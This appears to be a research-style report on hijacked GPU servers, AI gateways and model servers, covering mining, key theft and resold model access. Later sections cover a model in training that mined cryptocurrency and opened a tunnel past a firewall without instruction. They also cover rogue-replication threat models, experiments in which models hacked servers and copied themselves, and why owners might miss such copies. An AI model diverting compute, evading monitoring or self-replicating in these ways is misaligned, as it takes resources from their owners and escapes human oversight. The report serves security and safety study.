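Many owners collect GPU readings centrally with Nvidia's DCGM Exporter. It runs on each GPU server and publishes the load, temperature, memory use and power on a web page, which a central system reads at intervals. If that system keeps a history, an intruder who later takes over the GPU server can falsify new readings but not old ones.

*High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes a flaw in the exporter itself. Researchers at the security firm Lava found that some exporters also served debugging pages, which keep a request open for as long as the visitor asks. Enough simultaneous requests can use up the exporter's memory and crash it, with no login required. Nvidia rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10 and published a security bulletin on July 28, 2026. Markovic's report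 followed on October 9.

Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose exporters anyone on the internet could read. In four scans between March and May 2026, these servers listed more than 12,000 GPUs, including H100s, H200s and B300s. About a quarter of the servers also exposed the debugging pages. The researchers got the same result with Nvidia's unmodified official version, after first blaming the servers' owners.

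Crashing the exporter would be a crude way to hide a miner. The readings would stop, which triggers an alarm in a well-run monitoring system. An owner without such an alarm would see only a gap in a graph and might mistake it for a network fault.

The open pages may be more useful to an attacker than the crash. They show which GPUs a server has and how busy each one is, so an attacker could pick servers with idle H100s. The attacker would still need a way in, because the exporter only publishes readings and doesn't accept jobs. But a miner that ran only during a server's usual idle hours wouldn't slow the owner's work, so the owner would have one less reason to investigate.

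## Workloads other than mining

The attackers behind ShadowRay 2.0 also used Ray clusters to attack other servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw them run sockstress, a denial-of-service program that opens many connections to a server and keeps them open. The server has to reserve memory for each connection, so it eventually can't accept real visitors.

Lumelsky and Elbaz published a command that attacks port 3333, which they note mining pools commonly use, though they describe the targets as production websites. The target may well have been a rival's pool, since these attackers had already blocked rival pools on the machines they infected. The researchers also suggest that the attackers could rent out such attacks, but they name no customer and don't say whether any target went offline.

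The same hijacked clusters launched denial-of-service attacks and scanned for other Ray dashboards. Both activities need network connections but not accelerators, so the owner loses little computing time, but other networks may block the cluster's address.

### Passwords, data and model files

In the first ShadowRay campaign, the only theft Oligo documented from the job histories was of password hashes. The evidence of theft is a little stronger for the second campaign, in which Lumelsky and Elbaz report that attackers copied the login for a MySQL database from a Ray job's settings. The login gave full control of a database behind a working application, though the researchers don't report that anyone used the login.

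Some compromised machines also held files of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the file can run the model. Lumelsky and Elbaz write only that attackers "could steal" the weights. Copying them would take almost no accelerator time from the owner, even if the owner had used thousands of accelerator-hours to produce them.

*PCPJack*, a report by the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, describes a worm built entirely to steal credentials. SentinelLABS discovered the worm on April 28, 2026, through a script that begins by deleting TeamPCP's tools from the machine. When the worm finds an open Ray dashboard, it submits a job that searches for passwords and keys and then installs the worm there. It also spreads through Docker, Redis and several flaws in web software.

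The worm looks for credentials for email services, cloud accounts, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. SentinelLABS infers that the worm's operator planned spam, fraud, extortion or resale. A second set of programs on the same server also looks for OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

PCPJack has no miner, which SentinelLABS considers very unusual for an attack of this kind. The choice makes economic sense because an A100 would earn a miner about 60 cents a day at mid-2026 rates, and the mining load might alert the owner. Copying a payment-company key takes seconds, and the key could be worth much more.

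SentinelLABS studied the attacker's programs but gave no count of victims. The code is good evidence that the attacker meant to target Ray clusters, but it doesn't show that the worm ever entered one.

### How a stolen key replaces a GPU

Many companies send requests to commercial AI models through a gateway such as LiteLLM. The gateway stores the company's keys from model providers, attaches the right one to each request and passes the request on. The company's staff and programs use substitute keys, called virtual keys, that work only at the gateway.

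An attacker with a stolen provider key can get a model's output without controlling a GPU. The provider runs the model in its own data center for each request sent with the key and bills the key's owner. Each request uses the provider's accelerators only briefly, usually alongside other customers' requests, so money is a better measure of the loss than accelerator-hours. The attacker can't copy the model or run other programs on those accelerators, and loses access when someone cancels the key.

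This kind of theft, which Sysdig calls LLMjacking, can still run up a large bill. In 2024, Sysdig calculated a worst-case cost of $46,000 a day for a hypothetical victim, a figure that *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) repeats. That amount would rent roughly 480 to 640 A100s around the clock at $3 to $4 an hour each.

### Key theft and mining on the same gateway

A compromised LiteLLM gateway can give attackers both credentials and computing power for mining, as Microsoft (2026) found in an intrusion it described in August. The attackers probably combined two flaws, one that lets a logged-in user run commands on the gateway and another that lets an outsider bypass the login. They first copied provider keys, the gateway's master key and a database password from its environment variables. Then they prepared the machine for mining, tuned its CPU for RandomX and removed rival miners' scheduled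 tasks. They also used the stolen password to copy records of models and virtual keys from the gateway's database.

The CPU tuning suggests Monero or a similar coin. Microsoft doesn't report that anyone used the stolen keys.

The same report covers two other programs. On a server running RAGFlow, which lets models search a company's documents, the attackers altered the application to send them each new provider key as a user entered it. On a server running Kestra, which automates series of tasks, they installed a miner and read the settings of other containers, which often include passwords. Microsoft concludes that credential theft and "resource monetization" were common to the cases, but it saw no miner on the RAGFlow server.

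Other attackers seem to overlook the keys. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace found a miner on a rented Amazon machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy", which had permission to use Amazon's hosted models. The next day Darktrace saw suspicious use of credentials, but according to Security Buzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack*, the company couldn't confirm a connection to the miner. The intruder may have been mining for little money on a machine that could call expensive models.

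The cloud-security company Wiz ran decoy AI servers for 90 days and recorded credential theft as well as mining, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

### Selling and using other people's model servers

An attacker who finds an open model server can run the model on the owner's hardware without stealing a key. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers at a discount of 40% to 60%. In their account, bots search for open model servers, other machines test which ones give useful answers, and the marketplace sells the access. The tests usually came two to eight hours after public scanning.

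Cohen and Fogel recorded 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day, all on decoys run by their company, Pillar Security. By late January 2026, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect models to files and databases. Their overview doesn't give the number of real servers whose output the marketplace sold.

Clark describes an automated hacking tool that began sending requests on June 12, 2026, to an Ollama model server that had no login. The tool used the model to identify a target's software, choose a suitable flaw, write an attack and pick out passwords from stolen files. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and three more sessions two days later lasted about six and a half hours in total.

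All the targets were on private networks, and some were practice applications that the user had apparently set up. Clark concludes that the tool was still in development and acknowledges that it could have had a legitimate purpose. Sysdig could read every request, so the server may have been a decoy, although Clark doesn't say so. He also doesn't describe its hardware. Three of the four open models that the tool requested had only four to eight billion parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary graphics card.

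Zenity Labs, a security research group, saw similar preparations. One visitor checked which models an Ollama server had and then connected a set of hacking tools to it, but never gave the tools a target.

### An attempt to start H100 machines

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a November 2025 attack on an Amazon cloud account. The intruder found working credentials in public file storage and had administrator rights eight minutes later. The intruder then used several commercial and open models that Amazon hosts, at the victim's expense, before trying to rent high-end GPUs on the account.

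The intruder tried five times to start a machine with eight H100s, but Amazon had none available. The intruder then started one with eight A100s, which costs $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes. The run used two-thirds of an accelerator-hour, worth less than $3 at list price.

The intruder had also stored a script for setting up such a machine and training a model with 12 billion parameters. The script was supposed to download the training code from an Anthropic page that doesn't exist, so the training couldn't have started. Brucato and Clark take the nonexistent page as a sign that a language model wrote the script. Early in their report they write that the intruder launched GPU machines "for model training", but later they call the goal unclear and suggest that the intruder may instead have planned to resell the computing power.

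No public account documents an attacker training a model on a hijacked cluster. The evidence of attackers running models comes from the Ollama session and the resale market, where they used models already on the server.

### A model in training that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team connected with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the closest reported case to an AI system hijacking accelerators by itself. The team was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, a model that writes and runs code. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward.

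Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers that looked like mining and attempts to reach internal systems. The team first suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured network, but the alerts recurred across several runs and coincided with episodes in which the model was running code. The logs showed that the model had started the actions itself, although no task called for them.

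The model had used some of its assigned GPUs for mining. It had also opened an encrypted tunnel to an outside address, which could have let someone connect from the internet despite the firewall. The team calls these actions side effects of the training.

The matching times and logs are good evidence that the model's code caused the traffic, but they don't show why a model would mine. The team doesn't identify a coin, a wallet or anyone who received the money, and it doesn't give the number of GPUs or hours used. ROME was already running on these machines, so this isn't a case of a model breaking into someone else's cluster. It does show that an AI system can divert accelerators without being instructed to, and that the firewall can reveal this before the training results do.

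### Running a hostile model on stolen machines

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a system able to copy itself reliably could escape human control permanently, because switching off one server would no longer stop it. Exposed clusters might supply the computing power for such a system or for a hostile group. The attacker would need to reach enough accelerators, hold them long enough without the owners noticing, and have work that can run on scattered machines.

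Running a model requires little hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) tested whether models could break into a server and install a working copy of a model on it. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, which needed a single A100 GPU, copied itself in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of such runs, but it installed another Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights.

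In a further test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one rented machine to three others, in different countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. Each copy attacked the next machine through a different flaw.

The researchers made the targets easy to compromise and gave the model their addresses. Each target had one simple flaw, no defenses, a suitable GPU, and a stored login that the model needed. Air and colleagues expect that the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable GPU servers.

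Exposed Ray clusters reduce that obstacle, since they are easy to find and many have no login. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists identity checks among the remaining barriers to AI systems acquiring computing, but an open dashboard accepts jobs without checking who submits them. Oligo found A100s on compromised clusters, so at least some of these machines could probably run a capable open model.

Attackers have kept access to clusters for much longer than it takes to install a copy of a model. Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to install. One ShadowRay 2.0 session stayed open for at least 22 hours, and another cluster's connections to the attackers lasted 18 days. A model that fits on one node doesn't need a fast link to other nodes, and if an owner shuts down one copy, the others keep running.

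Owners could notice the download of the model weights (about 119 GB for the larger Qwen model) or an unfamiliar program using the GPU. But machine-learning teams often move large models and start new model servers, so these signs are easy to dismiss. A rival criminal's script might stop the program before the owner does, since scripts that kill other people's miners also kill any process that uses too much CPU.

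A few stolen nodes could therefore run a mid-sized open model for hours or days. This would save a hostile group little money, since an A100 rents for only $1 to $2 an hour, according to Air and colleagues. Theft would mainly help the group avoid leaving payment records or depending on a provider that could cut it off. If it only wanted a model's answers, a stolen API key would be simpler and give it a better model. An AI system trying to keep copies of itself running would need machines where it could load its weights, so exposed clusters would be more useful to it than API keys.

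### Training a large model on stolen machines

Training takes far more computing. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion such operations a second and might average 40% of that in a well-run job. At that rate, training a 12-billion-parameter model, the size in the intruder's script, on a trillion tokens would take about 160,000 A100-hours.

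The central estimate for the first ShadowRay campaign, 200,000 accelerator-hours, would be enough in total for the training, but it assumes 30 separate clusters with eight GPUs each, and the training would take more than two years on one of them. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 14 million A100-hours, about 37 times the central estimate for both campaigns combined.

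Combining the clusters is difficult because GPUs that train a model together normally exchange their results after every step. For a model with 12 billion parameters at two bytes each, each exchange is 24 GB. The A100 machine that the intruder rented has a 400-gigabit network connection, which can carry that in about half a second, while a one-gigabit internet connection would need more than three minutes. Some training methods exchange results only once every few hundred steps, so slow connections alone don't make training across the clusters impossible. The attacker would still have to keep replacing machines as owners and rivals removed them.

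Using one large cluster would avoid the slow connections between clusters. Judging by its price, the largest cluster Oligo described had at most about 150 A100s, and it may have had none. Training the 12-billion-parameter model on all 150 would take 44 days, more than twice as long as the longest connection Oligo recorded. The owner would also have to leave GPUs costing over $10,000 a day unused for six weeks, or not notice that their own jobs had stopped.

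Adjusting an existing open model, known as fine-tuning, takes far less computing than training a new one and can often be done on one node. Air and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training. A hijacker could plausibly do this within a day, though nobody has reported a case.

### Models that can break into protected networks

These calculations have assumed that attackers use clusters left open to everyone. AI models that can break into protected networks would give them more clusters to choose from. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In tests by the security company Irregular, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard hacking challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

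Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, but AISI notes that its simulated networks lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected real network. Neither OpenAI model solved any challenges that Irregular rates as Elite, the level above hard.

If such models worked as well against real networks, a hostile group could also reach protected GPU servers, making it easier to find enough machines to run models on. This would help much less with training, because the machines would still be scattered and their owners could still shut them down.

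Air and colleagues also distinguish the ability to copy a model from any tendency to do it unprompted. They cite AISI's tests up to 2025, which found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication. They also report that by May 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped treating autonomous replication as a capability that triggers stricter safeguards by itself.

They add that a rogue frontier model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's systems, or recreate them, before it could copy itself to stolen machines. Open-weight models don't have this problem but are less capable. In AISI's 2025 tests, they were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking. AISI later found a smaller gap but cautioned that this didn't show whether open models would match the most recent advances.
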